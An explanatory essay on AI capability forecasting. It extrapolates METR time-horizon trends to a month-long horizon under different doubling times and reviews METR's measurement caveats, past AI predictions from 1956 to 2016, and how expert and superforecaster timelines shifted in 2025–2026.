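Forecasts of this kind usually use METR's time horizons. A common target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, which is roughly how long a new employee needs to start being useful. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, so reaching 167 hours would take almost exactly five doublings.

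In January METR (2026) gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend goes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Time needed | Horizon of one work-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 976 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 650 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 440 days | February 2027 |

The choice of row depends on one's view of past AI progress. Someone who thinks progress has been steady has reason to use the whole series, while someone who thinks the pace changed in 2024 should use only the models since then. Their forecasts are 17 months apart, although they agree on every measurement.

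The choice of period matters more than errors in the starting point. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 were only half of METR's estimate, each date would be one doubling later, or three to six and a half months. But the doubling times are uncertain too. For models since 2023, METR's 95% interval runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the date anywhere from May 2027 to February 2028. For models since 2024, METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days, which would move the February 2027 date to May.

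### How firm the extrapolated dates are

METR corrected its estimates on March 3, 2026. METR (2026) explains in a later post that its software had penalised steep curves when fitting a model's success against task length. This made the curves too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

METR's correction hardly affects the forecast dates. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's corrected horizon of 293 minutes makes them 11 to 25 days later. The doubling times would also be slightly longer, because the correction lowered recent horizons more than early ones.

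The same post describes more serious problems. METR's curve gives strong models almost no chance of failing very short tasks, but they sometimes do fail them. When a METR researcher changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. Other reasonable curves lower the estimated horizons for recent models by up to 35%.

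The choice of tasks matters as much. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on the tasks METR has kept private. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at a few long ones that involve optimising something. On the fastest trend, the horizon would have been about 8.6 hours by then, so the model was well ahead of that trend or somewhat behind it, depending on whether a handful of tasks counted.

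METR also finds that a single person's time on a task can easily be three times too long or too short. METR has probably overestimated length most for the tasks that seem longest, which would make the best models' horizons too long. It roughly estimates that correcting for this would shorten those horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

None of the roughly 230 tasks took people longer than 30 hours, so a 167-hour horizon is also more than five times longer than anything in the data. The target is only a 50% chance of success at tidy, self-contained software tasks, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all the tasks that people are paid to do. A month-long horizon would therefore not be human-level AI, and nobody knows what horizon would be. In a January post on the limitations of the measurements (METR, 2026), one of METR's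 main researchers wrote that many people overstate how precise they are.

So far, the faster trends have been more accurate. By GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, the three doubling times implied horizons of about 14, 24 and 49 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's November update puts Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or 110 days. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra is closest to the fastest trend, and at 110 days per doubling a month-long horizon would arrive around April 2027. However, this account is second-hand, and METR had added longer tasks by then, which may explain part of the change.

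### Four forecasts from two histories

People who think most progress is recent may expect the burst to continue or to end, while those who think progress has been steady may mean that it grows by the same percentage each year or by the same amount. The table below shows what each belief implies from the same starting point, the 320 minutes of November 2025, and names someone with a similar view of AI in general.

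| View of the past | Assumption about the future | Month-long horizon | Similar view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent burst | It continues, with a doubling every 89 days | February 2027 | thezvi |
| Recent burst | It was a one-off, and doublings now take two years | late 2035 | Gary Marcus |
| Steady | The same percentage each year, with a doubling every 197 days | July 2028 | Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil |
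| Steady | The same amount each year, 47 minutes | about 2230 | Robin Hanson |

The two years in the second row are only an example, and METR's data fit exponential growth much better than the straight line in the last row. None of the people named has endorsed these dates. Whether someone thinks past progress was steady or mostly recent doesn't determine whose forecast is earlier. In the table, someone who believes in steady exponential growth expects month-long horizons seven years earlier than someone who believes in a burst that has ended.

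thezvi argues for the first row. He takes METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, sees no clear obstacle to further acceleration, and writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This goes beyond a constant doubling time, because he expects AI to keep shortening it.

Marcus has long held that deep learning is a real advance but will not lead to general intelligence. Someone can also expect a slowdown without sharing his doubts. When reasoning models were new, reinforcement learning used a small share of computing budgets, so companies could increase it much faster than their total budgets. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. If that early expansion caused the burst of progress, the pace should fall back, even if the older sources of progress continue.

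According to Infobae, METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the recent speedup could be a return to an earlier pace. The faster pace would then be more likely to last than if it were a one-off burst, but the speedup would be less of a reason to expect further acceleration.

Moravec and Kurzweil expected human-level machines before 2050, while Hanson's median estimate is about 2150, even though all three believe that nothing unusual has happened to the pace of progress.

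Forecasters therefore learn more from the reasons to expect a trend to continue than from its start date. If they know that a burst came from higher spending, they can ask how long companies can keep raising that spending. Knowing only that the burst began in 2024 doesn't let them tell the first row from the second.

### Forecasts from 1956 to 2016

Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasting for Open Philanthropy, found that forecasts of human-level AI were too optimistic mainly from 1956 to 1973. People often dismiss newer forecasts because of these earlier ones. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the champion. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would surpass human intelligence around 1978, which was 16 years away. By 1970 his guess was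 about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away.

These early researchers had a short record and a few striking programs to judge from. Some thought chess would reveal the general principles of intelligence, so they saw progress in chess as progress towards everything else. Computers eventually mastered chess without becoming generally intelligent.

Muehlhauser also thinks that writers exaggerate the early hype. A famous 1970 magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains many obvious errors. The earliest known survey, from 1972, shows more varied opinions. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The most common answer was right,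 but more than half of the respondents were too optimistic, since no such machine existed by 2022.

After about 1973, few experts suggested that human-level AI might come soon. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems. The record therefore contains one clear period of overconfidence about human-level AI, followed by decades of caution. It gives little support to the idea that experts always expect human-level AI too early.

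Driverless cars are a more recent test. In early 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail driverless rides in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, because nearly everyone he spoke to, including people who worked on the cars, thought the chance was below 50%. He lost, since Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified by the deadline.

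Christiano had put the chance at 60%. He later thought 30% to 40% would have been reasonable on the evidence he had in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as bad as 60%. He had underestimated the gap between a system that works well and one that works well enough. In 2023 he still expected the service fairly soon, giving a median of about two and a half years for it to reach ten of the country's fifty largest cities, which meant early 2026. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and 15 cities by October 2026, so this second forecast was close, though some of those 15 may not be among the fifty largest. Predicting another decade's delay because of the missed deadline would have been a bigger mistake than his 2016 forecast.

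### How forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that a large panel has come to expect somewhat more from AI. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panellists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of the participants moved by no more than a point in either direction.

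The panel also gave dates for AGI, which the survey defines as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at almost all the useful work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, and the median superforecaster's date is 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that they don't, the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not moves from 2050 to the late 2050s.

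Their short-term forecasts are easier to check. METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

Experts gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. METR says that 80% and 50% horizons have grown at similar rates, and even at the slowest of its three rates, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in August 2027. Reaching it in mid-2030 would mean doubling only about every 21 months, three times the doubling time at METR's slowest rate. The experts must have expected progress to slow sharply or doubted that the past trend was a good guide. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was closer to the trend.

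The acceleration at Anthropic surprised the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt as well as METR's team. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that 1.3 could still be right.

But not all recent forecasts have been too cautious. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI research speeding up until machines far surpass people within a few years. thezvi writes that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of this scenario, while OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which Naam examined, has been falling further behind it. Both can be right, because METR's estimate rests largely on test scores and Naam's comes from the everyday work of researchers.
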